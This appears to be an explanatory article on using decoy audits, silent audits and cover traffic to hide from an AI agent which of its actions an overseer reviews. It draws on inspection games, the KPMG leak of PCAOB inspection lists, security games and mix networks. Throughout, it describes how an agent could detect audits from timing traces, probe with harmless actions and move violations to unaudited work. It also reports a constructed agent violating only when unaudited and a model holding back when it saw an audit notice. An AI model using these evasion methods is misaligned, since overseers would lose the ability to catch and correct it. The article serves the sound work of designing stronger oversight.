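# Cover traffic and decoy audits for hiding which AI actions are reviewed

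## What a decoy audit is and what it is meant to hide

A decoy audit looks like a review to the party being overseen, but nobody reviews anything. It is meant to keep that party from working out which of its actions an overseer really checks. The idea combines inspection theory with defences that engineers built for communication networks, where an observer who cannot read a message can still see that it was sent. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces inspection theory from the arms-control problems of the 1960s into auditing and accounting.

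The idea has a new use with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that send mail, write files and call other software on a user's behalf. Agents act far more often than anyone can check. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system in which a set of rules selects some of an agent's pending actions for a second language model to inspect. If the inspection finds something wrong, the system blocks the action and shuts the agent down. The other actions go ahead without inspection.

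Suppose an agent under a regime like this takes 1,000 actions a day, in 100 jobs of ten actions each. Every morning the overseer picks ten jobs at random and has a second model check every action in them before it takes effect. The 100 checked actions come back slightly later than unchecked ones because they have to wait for a verdict.

An *audit* is the review of one action, thorough enough to catch a violation with a known probability. The 100 actions drawn are the *selection*, and their share of the total, 10%, is the *audit rate*. The *inspectee* is the party whose actions may be audited, in this case the agent. A *trace* is anything the inspectee can observe that is more likely when an action is being audited than when it is not, such as the small delay in the example. A *decoy audit* produces the trace without the review. In the example, the overseer would delay some unchecked actions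 for about as long as a check takes.

### The audit rate that deters

How much auditing is enough depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. Say that a violation is worth $g$ if the overseer misses it and costs $L$ if the overseer catches it, and that behaving properly is worth zero. With probability $p$ of an audit, and an audit that always catches a violation, violating does not pay when

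$$(1-p)\,g - p\,L \le 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If the loss $L$ from getting caught is 19 times the gain $g$ from getting away with it, the threshold is $1/20$, or 5%. It is 20% with $L = 4g$ and 1% with $L = 99g$, so the threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of $L$. If an audit catches violations with probability $c$, the required rate rises to $g/(c(g+L))$. The overseer in the example, auditing at 10% against a threshold of 5%, can therefore miss up to half of the violations in the actions it audits and still meet the required rate.

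The formula is an old result from the two-by-two game between inspector and inspectee, which von Stengel (2014) solves in *Recursive Inspection Games* as a building block for longer games. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same fraction for AI training, starting from Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime as a calculation of expected gain. In its setup, one model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. If the solver gets a bonus $\Omega$ for misbehaving, and earns $r_A$ for a good verdict and $r_M$ for a bad one, the equilibrium audit probability is $\Omega/(r_A - r_M)$. The solver keeps the bonus even when caught, so its net loss is $L = r_A - r_M - \Omega$, and with $g = \Omega$ the two expressions agree.

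Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in a deliberately minimal sense. A model has an incentive toward a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In this sense, the threshold describes the direction in which training pushes the model. For an agent that does plan ahead, the loss $L$ might come from retraining, losing access or being shut down, and nobody has a good way to quantify it. The 5% is an illustration, but a useful one for seeing the effect of a trace.

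### How a trace defeats a random draw

At 10%, the overseer in the example is well above the threshold, and a violation in a job chosen blindly has an expected value of $0.9g - 0.1 \times 19g = -g$. But the agent can begin each job with a harmless action, such as opening a file, and note how long the reply takes. If every audited action comes back late and no other action does, the agent can identify the ten audited jobs on the first step and violate in the other 90 without being caught. The agent can do this even though the draw is random and it can't predict the result, because it learns the result before it has to decide whether to violate.

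A trace need not be this clean to do damage. Call the share of audited jobs that the agent recognises its *hit rate*, $h$, and the share of unaudited jobs that it wrongly takes for audited ones its *false-alarm rate*, $f$. For a job that shows no sign of an audit, deterrence at audit rate $a$ holds only if

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-h}{1-f} \ge \frac{g}{L}.$$

With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that a quiet-looking job is under audit falls from 10% to about 1.2%, below the 5% threshold. At that false-alarm rate, any hit rate above 55% defeats the deterrent.

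*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) examines how the same leak affects measurement. Its overseer audits a random fifth of an agent's episodes and uses the violations it finds to estimate the overall violation rate. In a simulation of 500 episodes, a constructed agent is given the audit signal directly. It attempts the violation in 79.2% of episodes, while the overseer's estimate is 0.0%. The agent was built as a worst case, so the result is not a finding about any real model, but it shows why the failure is hard to notice. The audits all come back clean, as they would if the agent never attempted a violation. More auditing is an inefficient fix, because an agent that can tell exactly which episodes are audited remains free to violate in all the others.

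Real monitors leave traces of this kind. In a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, an audit added 6.8 milliseconds without changing the agent's visible output. This roughly doubled the median response time, and the agent's ordinary tools returned timestamps precise enough to reveal the delay. Zhu and colleagues did not establish that any real model exploits timing, but they found that gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, would follow a planted instruction to hold back when it saw an explicit audit notice.

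Suppose the overseer adds decoys by delaying ten unaudited jobs along with the ten audited ones. The agent sees 20 slow jobs and cannot tell which ten are audited, but it doesn't need to, because the other 80 jobs are fast and all of them are safe. Delaying only some of the unaudited jobs reduces the number of safe jobs without eliminating them. To eliminate them, the overseer can delay all 1,000 actions, which is called *full cover*, or make some of the real audits *silent*, meaning that they leave no trace. If four of the ten audits are silent, a fast job has a 4 in 94 chance of being audited, or 4.3%, which is just below the threshold. Adding fourteen decoys then cuts the number of fast jobs to 80 and raises that chance to 5%.

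In the version of the general condition that Zhu and colleagues prove, the probability of showing an audit-like prompt may depend on what has happened so far but not on the secret draw, and the real check happens silently. They tested this on recorded outcomes from a real model, resampled to imitate long runs. The overseer's upper estimate of the violation rate stayed reliable at every decoy rate they tried, but when a notice appeared only on audited episodes, the estimate covered the true rate in just 7% of runs. This appears to be the closest thing to a published test of decoy audits on an AI system, but it tested only the statistics. No live agent had to tell a decoy from a real audit, and the researchers did not measure the burden that decoys place on users.

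### What network defences contribute

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not that somebody sent it, when, how large it was or which way it went. *Traffic analysis* means drawing conclusions from this remaining information. IT Law Wiki's *Traffic analysis* quotes a definition from an Internet privacy document that covers the presence, amount, direction, timing and size of data flows, "even if flows are encrypted". *Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007) gives the example of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. In interactive use, SSH sends each keystroke as a separate packet, so an eavesdropper can count the characters in a password without decrypting any of them. Encrypted web pages also leak information, because the sizes of a page and its images are often enough to identify it. Intelligence services like traffic data because computers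 can collect and process it far more cheaply than people can read messages.

One remedy is *cover traffic*, dummy messages sent so that an observer cannot tell when, or to whom, the real ones go. The other is *padding*, filler added inside or alongside real data. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry *Traffic Flow Confidentiality (TFC) Padding* that such padding is meant to obscure the length and frequency of what somebody sends. Rennhard and Plattner, in *Practical Anonymity for the Masses with Mix-Networks*, illustrate the principle with two users whose packets pass through the same relay. One sends three packets and the other sends two, so an observer who sees three packets leave in one direction and two in another can match senders to destinations without reading anything. If the relay instead exchanges a constant stream with every neighbour, filling the gaps with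 dummies, the observer can no longer make that match at that relay.

Militaries have used decoy radio traffic to hide their plans. Danezis and Clayton recount that before Pearl Harbor the Japanese navy moved its carriers' radio operators ashore so that American listeners would believe the fleet was still in port. In 1991 British forces replayed radio traffic from an exercise a few weeks earlier and misled Iraqi forces about where the attack would come. The first deception used real operators and the second used real recordings, which suggests that decoys are more believable when they are made from real activity.

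The central similarity between cover traffic and decoy audits is that both hide a choice from an observer who sees only its side effects. Both work to the extent that they stop those side effects from depending on the choice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The eavesdropper on a network is usually an outsider watching other people's messages, whereas an AI agent is watching its own actions. It knows what it did, picks what to do next, and can use harmless actions as probes. It may even control the size of the trace an audit leaves. In the monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, the audit had to go back over everything the agent had read, so the delay grew with the amount the agent had read. The agent is more like an active attacker on a network, who inserts and blocks traffic and runs some of the relays. Rennhard and Plattner conclude that such an attacker can usually find out whether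 they control both ends of a connection, whatever dummy traffic scheme is used.

Consequences can also help the agent tell decoys from real audits. A real audit that finds a violation leads to a response, such as a blocked action, a correction or a shutdown, while a decoy does not. An agent that commits a small violation during an apparent audit and sees no response therefore has evidence that the audit was a decoy. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the broader worry that feeding monitoring results back to an agent may let it recognise the monitoring and change its behaviour.

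Other differences help the overseer. It controls the channel, whereas someone using a public network has to send the real message over one that the adversary watches. The overseer can therefore coarsen the timestamps the agent receives, and can copy the agent's logs to read later. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes similar monitoring, with records sent out through a one-way channel and findings stored where the agent can't read them, though it too warns that the agent may still realise it is being watched. Network users have no real counterpart to the silent audit, and where an overseer can use one, decoys look like a roundabout solution.

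An overseer cannot always wait until after an action to audit it. If the audit is meant to stop the action, such as sending an e-mail, it has to happen first. Zhu and colleagues recommend auditing after the fact by default, but they list cases in which even an overseer who only wants to measure violations must audit earlier. Retention rules may forbid keeping the data that the reviewer needs. A faithful check may have to run alongside the live task, since a replay would be a different run. Or the system may have to decide about the audit before it asks a user for permission. Decoys are useful mainly in these situations.

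An overseer also needs secrecy for less time than a network user, who may want to conceal a correspondent for years. An audit draw has to stay secret only until the agent commits to the action. If the overseer in the example drew each action separately instead of drawing whole jobs, the agent would notice the delay on the third action too late to use it for that action, and could infer nothing from it about the fourth. Zhu and colleagues find that a fresh draw for each call neutralises the timing leak in their simulations. The drawback is that the overseer then measures violations per action, and an agent can lower that rate by adding harmless actions to its work.

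### Two secrets and a public policy

So far the secret has been whether a particular action is under audit. An agent can also profit from learning what the overseer tends to audit, and a trace that arrives after the action still helps with that. Over several weeks, an agent might learn from the delays that mail to outside addresses is checked half the time and edits to temporary files never are. It can then move its violations to the temporary files without detecting any single audit. To do this it needs a way to accumulate evidence, such as memory, shared notes or further training. The live runs by Zhu and colleagues started afresh each time, so they don't show how well real models would do it. Decoys spread evenly over all actions hide individual audits better than they hide the pattern, because the extra delays on outside mail still stand out with enough observations.

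Even counting past inspections can help an inspectee avoid being caught. In the games that von Stengel studies, the inspectee sees each inspection once it has happened. Suppose there are two occasions for a violation, the inspector has one inspection, and $L = 19g$. If the inspectee never learns when the inspection took place, a coin toss between the occasions gives each a 50% risk, ten times the threshold. If it does learn, an inspection on the first occasion tells it that a violation on the second carries no risk. The inspector's best plan is then to inspect the first occasion with a probability of only 1 in 21, and the inspectee can still expect to gain $g/21$. The overseer with ten audits a day has the same problem, because an agent that has counted ten slow jobs by mid-afternoon knows that no more jobs will be audited that day. The overseer can fix this by deciding independently for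 each job whether to audit it, with no fixed daily quota.

The overseer does not need to keep its policy secret. Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary that knows the audit rule and all the probabilities and lacks only the random seed behind each draw. Announcing the policy can even help the overseer. The inspection literature uses the term "inspector leadership" for an inspector committing in advance to a randomised schedule. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, so the inspector does better than it would without the commitment. An overseer could likewise announce that it audits 10% of jobs and delays a further 30% as decoys, provided that the jobs it does not delay also face enough silent audits.

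Publishing the audit policy conflicts with hiding the pattern of audits only when the overseer cannot audit every type of action at its threshold rate. If outside mail and temporary files both face an audit risk above their own $g/(g+L)$, the agent gains nothing by learning which risk is higher. If temporary files face no audits, the policy works only while the agent doesn't know this, so publishing the policy defeats it. The draws must also be unpredictable. "Audit every tenth job" sets a rate of 10%, but an agent that counts jobs knows in advance which one will be audited next. When a rule depends on the agent's visible history, Zhu and colleagues mix in a secret key so that the agent cannot compute the result without it.

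## The KPMG case and the cost of a leaked audit selection

In March 2016 the accounting firm KPMG learned which of its bank audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was planning to inspect, while it could still edit the files. The PCAOB is the regulator that checks the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It normally keeps both its list of targets and its method of choosing them confidential until it notifies the firm. KPMG is the inspectee here, each of its client audits is like an AI agent's action, and a PCAOB inspection is like the review of that action.

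The facts come from *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and KPMG admitted them. The firm was under pressure after the PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before.

### Three years of lists

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus areas for each, and the criteria behind the choices. Within days his new superiors asked for the list. KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the listed audits, so it was too late to edit most of them, and it appears that nobody changed any. The firm used the list to tell some audit partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. It also passed the criteria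 to a consultant it had hired to predict the 2016 selections.

The 2016 list arrived earlier in the cycle. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had issued its audit reports on all of them but was still within the 45 days that professional standards allow for assembling the final file. Over the next few weeks, Sweet and others reviewed the audit papers for seven listed banks and proposed revisions for the responsible teams to make.

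To hide what they were doing, a partner e-mailed the people in charge of all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme, saying that head office needed some more information to finish. Only seven of those banks were on the leaked list, so the requests to the other 28 were in effect decoys that hid KPMG's review of the seven.

In February 2017 Wada passed on 47 stock-market symbols, which his contact took to be the final list for the year. This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could change the audit work as well as the paperwork. One senior partner called the list "information that's too good not to use". The blanket e-mail of 2016 had not exposed the scheme, but now Sweet warned certain audit partners individually, and one of them began to suspect that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

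KPMG settled for $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covers widespread cheating on internal training exams, so not all of it is for the leak. The firm also had to retain an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that in the criminal cases against individuals, the government conceded after a ruling in another case that its trial evidence had not shown the confidential information to be "property", and that an appeals court sent two of the cases back for dismissal in December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that four other defendants had their fraud convictions vacated.

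### What advance notice bought

Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans that may not be repaid. In the 2016 inspections they made no comments on the general allowance. They marked two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events", meaning that the PCAOB wanted to learn what had made them so good. After KPMG admitted the leak, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work in six of them.

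This comparison is uncontrolled. The groups are small, the banks differ, and the PCAOB knew about the misconduct when it inspected the second group. Still, the SEC order records that one of the partners involved feared that without a list the following year, the deficiencies would come back and be hard to explain. Anyone relying on the first results would have concluded that KPMG had fixed its loan-loss audits, just as the overseer in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues estimated a violation rate of zero.

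KPMG had a leaked list in both 2015 and 2016, but only the 2016 list arrived while most of the files were still open. A leaked selection is most useful to an inspectee that can still change what the inspector will see.

### Selections that leak without theft

KPMG had hired its consultant before Sweet arrived, which suggests that it thought the selections were at least partly predictable. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, the regulator chooses most audits because it sees a heightened risk of serious errors in the accounts, based on factors such as company size, industry developments and the record of the firm and partner. An audit firm can observe many of these factors itself, so it might be able to predict some selections. Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* cites a 2013 study by Houston and Stefaniak in which a majority of US audit partners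 tried to predict which of their engagements the PCAOB would select.

The better evidence that such attempts succeed comes from the inspections that audit firms run on themselves. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* found that partners at the largest US firms could predict when they would be inspected and which of their audits the firm would pick. The teams then concentrated their effort on that audit. Effort returned to its earlier level immediately after a good result, but stayed higher on that client for several years after a bad one.

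The published version, Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, adds that the extra effort made a favourable rating more likely. It also reports some evidence that the client's financial reporting improved in the inspection year. An inspection that people expect may therefore improve the inspected audit, but it is a poor guide to the quality of audits that nobody inspected.

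Bhaskar ran a laboratory experiment to examine what happens to those other audits. Each participant played an auditor with two clients over 20 periods, and one client was more likely to have misstated its accounts. Some participants faced possible inspections, which fell more often on the riskier client, and the rest faced none. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that the most profitable choices were the same in both groups.

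Participants who faced inspections put more effort into the riskier client and no more into the safer one. They also issued the safer client a clean report after a strong signal that its accounts were wrong more often than participants who faced no inspections. Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety that narrows attention, and a supplementary study suggests that it happens mainly when resources are tight. There is no reason to expect such anxiety in an AI agent, but an agent could still shift its effort, because that requires only limited resources and some idea of where the inspector will look.

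The PCAOB now draws some of its inspections at random to make them less predictable. Bhaskar estimates that it inspected the audits of about 9% of US public companies in 2018, close to the 10% audit rate in the AI agent example. But this average is a poor measure of deterrence if the risk of inspection is concentrated on audits that their partners can identify. For an audit that looks safe from inspection, the random draws may be the only source of risk, so their smaller rate has to exceed the deterrence threshold.

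### A leak in a game of guards and targets

Researchers who plan security patrols have quantified how much a leak harms the defender. In a *security game*, a defender randomly assigns $k$ guards to $n$ targets, and an attacker picks one target to attack. In the usual model, the attacker knows how often each target has a guard but not where the guards are today. In *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), the attacker may also learn, before choosing, whether one particular target has a guard.

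Their small example has four targets and two guards. An attack on a guarded target earns the defender 1 at targets 1 and 2, and 2 at targets 3 and 4. An attack on an unguarded target costs the defender 2 at targets 1 and 2, and 1 at targets 3 and 4. The attacker's payoff is the opposite of the defender's. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. Every target then has an expected value of zero:

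$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-2)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2)+\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)=0.$$

The simplest of the many ways to achieve those frequencies is to guard targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded. If it is, the attacker knows that 3 and 4 are open and attacks one of them, so the defender loses 1. If it isn't, the attacker attacks target 1 and the defender loses 2. On average the defender loses $\tfrac{2}{3}(1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(2)=\tfrac{4}{3}$.

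A second plan keeps the same frequencies but mixes all six possible pairs of targets. Seeing a guard at target 1 now reveals much less about the other targets, and the loss falls to 8/9. Most of the remaining loss comes from days when the attacker sees that target 1 is open. The best plan prevents this by keeping one guard at target 1 every day. The other guard is at target 2 on 5/9 of days and at targets 3 and 4 on 2/9 each.

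| Plan | Defender's payoff, no leak | Defender's payoff, target 1 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | 0 | −4/3 |
| Mix all six pairs, same frequencies | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always guard 1, move the other guard around | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Under the third plan, the attacker learns nothing by looking at target 1, because the answer is always the same. This resembles full cover, except that the constant signal comes from a real guard and uses half of the defender's force. The defender also loses 1/3 when nothing leaks, in exchange for protection against a leak.

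Xu and colleagues then compared methods on payoffs from the security checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A defender who ignored the leak lost about twice as much to it as one who planned for it as well as possible in the simulated games, and about one and a half times as much on the airport data. Even the best plan lost a good deal when any target might leak, but it did almost as well as if there were no leak when only five of the 20 targets could.

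The standard method did badly partly because it uses so few combinations. With 20 targets and ten guards, it rotates among at most 21 of the 184,756 possible deployments, so one leak can rule out most of those 21. Shuffling the order of the targets before each draw spreads the plan over far more combinations with almost no downside. When every target could leak, shuffling came close to the best possible result.

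Finding the exact best plan is much harder. Without a leak, the defender only has to choose the share of days on which each target is guarded. With a leak, the defender also has to choose how often each *pair* of targets is guarded at the same time, because an attacker who learns whether one target is guarded can use that frequency to infer whether the other is. Twenty targets make 190 pairs, and not every set of 190 numbers corresponds to a plan that ten guards could carry out.

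Xu and colleagues show that optimising over the sets that do is at least as hard as finding the $k$ points in a network with the most links among them. That problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The optimisation is manageable if only a few targets can leak, because the work grows exponentially only in the number of those targets.

The guards in the game are linked because there are always exactly $k$ of them, so a guard in one place leaves one fewer for the others. Independent draws with no fixed quota would break this link, if the reviewer can handle a varying workload. The same remedy applies to an AI agent that counts slow jobs.

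### An auditee that knows the dates

The guard game covers a single attack. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports repeatedly under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has the largest online platforms publish reports every six months. Each run has 12 rounds, representing six years. In each round the company reports a figure between 0 and 1, and in audited rounds the auditor compares it with the true value. With a sample of 1,000 and a value near 0.5, the auditor flags any gap above about 0.03.

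One simulated company, which the benchmark calls OffAuditDrift, knows the audit dates and tells the truth on those rounds, but adds 0.05 on all the others. Burnat and Davidson ran it 30 times against each of five audit policies, and none caught it. Choosing four of the 12 rounds at random did no better than auditing every third round, because the company knew the drawn dates in advance. A policy that switches to auditing every round after a suspicious gap appears also failed, because the company was honest on the two rounds that this policy always audits and so never triggered the switch.

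They then kept the random rule public but hid the dates it had drawn. OffAuditDrift can't run without the dates, so they replaced it with two simpler companies. One exaggerated in every round, and the other was honest only in the rounds it guessed would be audited. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, the first after an average of 1.3 rounds and the second after 2.1.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. However the simulation runs, a company that knows the audit dates and lies only on other dates cannot be caught. A company that guesses four dates out of 12 escapes only if all four guesses are correct, a chance of 1 in 495. Burnat and Davidson note that the benchmark has no payoffs and no learning, and that neither substitute is necessarily the company's best response. The benchmark is still useful for showing how sharply the outcome depends on knowing the drawn dates, since a company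 that knows only the rule and the number of audits can still be caught.

Secrecy also achieved less than the detection rate suggests. For each unaudited round, the benchmark multiplies the exaggeration by the number of people the report covers, then adds up the results. The total was 400 both for OffAuditDrift under four audits with known dates and for the company that exaggerated all the time under four secret ones. Being caught had no consequences in the simulation, so the company kept exaggerating. Hidden dates make detection possible, but they deter only if detection has consequences for the inspectee.

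### Would false entries have helped?

The PCAOB could have padded its internal lists with audits it did not intend to inspect. In 2016, Sweet's team had a few weeks to work through the papers. With 39 names instead of 13, the team would have had to spread the same hours over three times as many files or skip some real targets. That would probably have made the leak less useful. But KPMG had already issued its audit reports, so the extra care would mostly have improved the paperwork. In 2017, the audits were still in progress, so false names might have done some good by drawing extra staff to audits the PCAOB would never have checked.

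Adding decoys to a complete list would not have better protected the audits left off it, just as decoy delays alone put none of the AI agent's fast jobs at risk of review. Bhaskar's results suggest that the unlisted audits might even get worse if the firm moved staff from them to the audits on the padded list.

Padding the list with false names does little to raise the chance that an unlisted audit will be inspected. At a hypothetical firm with 500 audits, the regulator will inspect 50 and keeps ten of those off any list that could leak. Each of the 460 unlisted audits then has a 10/460, or 2.2%, chance of inspection. Adding 50 false names to the list raises that chance to 10/410, or 2.4%. Keeping 20 real targets off the list instead of ten, with no false names, raises it to 20/470, or 4.3%.

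False names would also have had to look plausible to people who knew the selection criteria, as KPMG did by then. Because the leak came from inside the PCAOB, the names would have had to fool its own inspectors too, who need an accurate list to plan their work. A few false names might have been more useful for tracing the leak. If each person with access had received a slightly different list, unusual activity on one false name could have pointed to the source. But the PCAOB would have needed a way to see that activity, and in 2016 KPMG was hiding it by sending a request to all 35 banks.

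The remedies that followed the leak were simpler. The PCAOB replaced the compromised selections with new ones, which works if the overseer learns of the leak in time. KPMG cut the period for finalising its electronic files from 45 days to two business days, which leaves much less time to act on a leaked name. Neither step would stop a firm from using a list that arrives while the audit is still in progress, as happened in 2017. The PCAOB could prevent that by selecting audits only after the files lock, when a firm that learned the names could do little except rehearse its answers. An overseer that must approve an AI agent's action before it takes effect cannot delay selection in this way.

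## Dummy messages in mix networks

KPMG got its lists from insiders. An inspectee with no such source can still learn what an overseer tends to audit by recording the delays or other traces that audits leave. Researchers have studied this kind of learning in *mix networks*, sets of relays that hide who writes to whom from an observer who may count messages for months. They have worked out how fast the observer learns and how much dummy messages slow that learning.

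### How a mix works

A mix is a relay server that collects messages encrypted by users and forwards them in batches. Once it has several messages, it transforms each one cryptographically, so that no outgoing message resembles an incoming one, and sends them out in random order. An observer who sees ten messages arrive and ten leave can't match them by content, appearance or order.

A *threshold mix* releases a batch of messages whenever it has collected a fixed number, and a *timed mix* releases one at fixed intervals. Each release completes a *round*. A *pool mix* also holds some messages back. In the version relevant here, each waiting message leaves with probability $\alpha$ at the end of a round and otherwise stays to mix with the next arrivals. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the messages leave at once, a quarter leave one round later, and the average wait is one round. The observer then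 has to consider receivers from several rounds as possible addressees of any one message.

Users can send dummy messages to the mix along with their real ones, and the mix recognises and discards the dummies. This hides how many real messages each user sends. The mix can also add dummies to its output, which the receivers discard, to hide how many real messages each receiver gets.

### Learning who writes to whom

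If Alice sends one message in a round of ten, any of the ten outgoing messages could be hers. But an observer can profile her much more easily over many rounds if she keeps writing to the same people. Danezis's *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* describes an efficient way to do this, by comparing what receivers get in rounds when Alice is active with what they get when she isn't.

Suppose each round has ten messages, and Bob receives 0.5 of them on average when Alice is absent. Each message from the other users then has a 5% chance of going to him. When Alice sends one of the ten messages, his average rises to 0.85. The other nine messages account for $9 \times 0.05 = 0.45$ of this, and the remaining 0.40 comes from Alice's message, so about 40% of her messages go to Bob.

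The number of messages Bob receives varies by about 0.8 from one round to the next. An estimate from 100 of Alice's rounds is therefore typically off by about 0.08, and one from 10,000 rounds by about 0.008. Using a hundred times as many rounds thus cuts the squared error by a factor of a hundred.

A method based on *least squares* does this for all users at once. Write $x_i^r$ for the number of messages that user $i$ sends in round $r$, $y_j^r$ for the number that receiver $j$ gets, and $p_{j,i}$ for the share of $i$'s messages that go to $j$. In a mix that holds nothing back, the observer looks for the shares that best explain what each receiver got, which means minimising

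$$\sum_r \Big( y_j^r - \sum_i p_{j,i}\, x_i^r \Big)^2.$$

*A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (Pérez-González, Troncoso and Oya, 2019) proves that the error of this estimate tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, as long as users keep the same habits. In a simulation with 100 users and 10,000 rounds, a version of the attack that only allows valid probabilities took less than two seconds, while a more accurate rival method took over four hours. Larger batches barely change the error for a given number of rounds, but the observer has to wait longer for each round to fill.

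Real people change their habits, so Pérez-González and colleagues also ran about 220,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron through a simulated mix. The error was less predictable than with artificial users but still fell as the observer watched more rounds. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2019), in *Understanding the Effects of Real-World Behavior in Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, analysed the same attack using e-mails, mailing lists and location check-ins. A user is easier to profile if they write to few people, or if they are very active in some rounds and absent from others, because the observer can then see a clearer difference between rounds with and without their messages.

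### What dummies add

Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, in *Do dummies pay off?* (2014), extend the least-squares attack to a timed pool mix with dummies. Their observer sees every message enter and leave the mix, and knows the mix's settings and the average number of dummies. The observer cannot tell a dummy from a real message. With the terms slightly rearranged, the expected squared error in the estimate of $p_{j,i}$ is roughly

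$$\text{MSE}_{j,i} \approx \frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{r_j}{\lambda_i}\cdot\left(1+\frac{\delta_i}{\lambda_i}\right)\cdot\left(1+\frac{m_j}{r_j}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of rounds watched and $\alpha$ is the chance that a waiting message leaves the pool in a given round. On average, user $i$ sends $\lambda_i$ real messages and $\delta_i$ dummies per round, while receiver $j$ gets $r_j$ real messages and $m_j$ dummies from the mix. The approximation requires a long observation period and assumes that no user accounts for much of the total traffic or sends a large share of their messages to one receiver.

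The dummies appear only in the last two factors, each of which is one plus a ratio of dummies to real messages. If Alice sends one dummy with every real message, she doubles the observer's squared error. But the error also falls as $1/\rho$, so the observer can offset her dummies by watching twice as long, and the estimate still converges on the truth however many she sends.

Delaying messages works the same way and can be a better trade-off than adding dummies. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second factor is 3, so an average wait of one round triples the squared error without any dummies.

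Oya and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 senders, 100 receivers and an average of 500 real messages per round. They added 500 dummies per round and spread them in proportion to each user's real traffic. If the senders send all the dummies, or the mix does, the predicted squared error is $1 + 500/500 = 2$ times what it was. With 250 on each side, the prediction is

$$\left(1+\frac{250}{500}\right)\left(1+\frac{250}{500}\right) = 2.25,$$

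and the simulated figure was 2.26. An observer who needed 10,000 rounds to reach a given accuracy would now need about 22,500. In those same 10,000 rounds, the typical error would be only one and a half times as large, since 2.25 is the increase in its square.

Because the two factors multiply, an even split becomes more valuable as the budget grows. These figures follow from the formula:

| Dummies per real message | Observation time, all dummies on one side | Observation time, dummies split evenly |
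|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 2× | 2.25× |
| 2 | 3× | 4× |
| 4 | 5× | 9× |
| 18 | 19× | 100× |

Splitting the dummies evenly between the senders and the mix is best when the aim is to protect every pair of users by the same factor. Oya and colleagues also looked for the split that best protects whichever pair is easiest to profile. In their simulation, this split gave about 40% of the dummies to the senders and 60% to the mix. The number of dummies a sender needs to reach a fixed standard of protection grows roughly with the square of the number of real messages they send, so frequent senders need many more.

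On the sending side, Alice benefits only from her own dummies, because the observer knows how many the other users send on average and can subtract that average. Mallesh and Wright, in *Countering Statistical Disclosure with Receiver-bound Cover Traffic*, found the same in simulations of the simpler attack that compares rounds with and without Alice. Other users' dummies hindered an observer who ignored them, but not one who accounted for them.

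Dummy messages from the mix helped, but how much depended on how many messages other users sent. Mallesh and Wright measured how many rounds the observer needed to identify ten of Alice's 32 contacts. When the other users sent about 125 messages per round, even three mix dummies for every real message made little difference. When they sent about 1,700, two mix dummies per real message, combined with Alice's own dummies and enough delay, increased the number needed to more than a million rounds, or about 115 years at one round an hour.

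These gains depend on dummies that look exactly like real messages. If the observer in the 500-message simulation could recognise half of the dummies, the factor of 2.25 would fall to $1.25^2$, or about 1.56, and if the observer could recognise all of them, it would fall to 1. Mallesh and Wright point out that dummies disguised as encrypted e-mails are easy to discount when few of the real e-mails are encrypted.

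### The anonymity trilemma

Identifying the author of one particular message is a different task from learning Alice's habits. In 2018, Das, Meiser, Mohammadi and Kate proved a limit on how well any network in a broad class can hide a message's author from an observer. Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma* summarises the result by saying that a network can have only two of three properties: strong anonymity, low bandwidth overhead and low delay.

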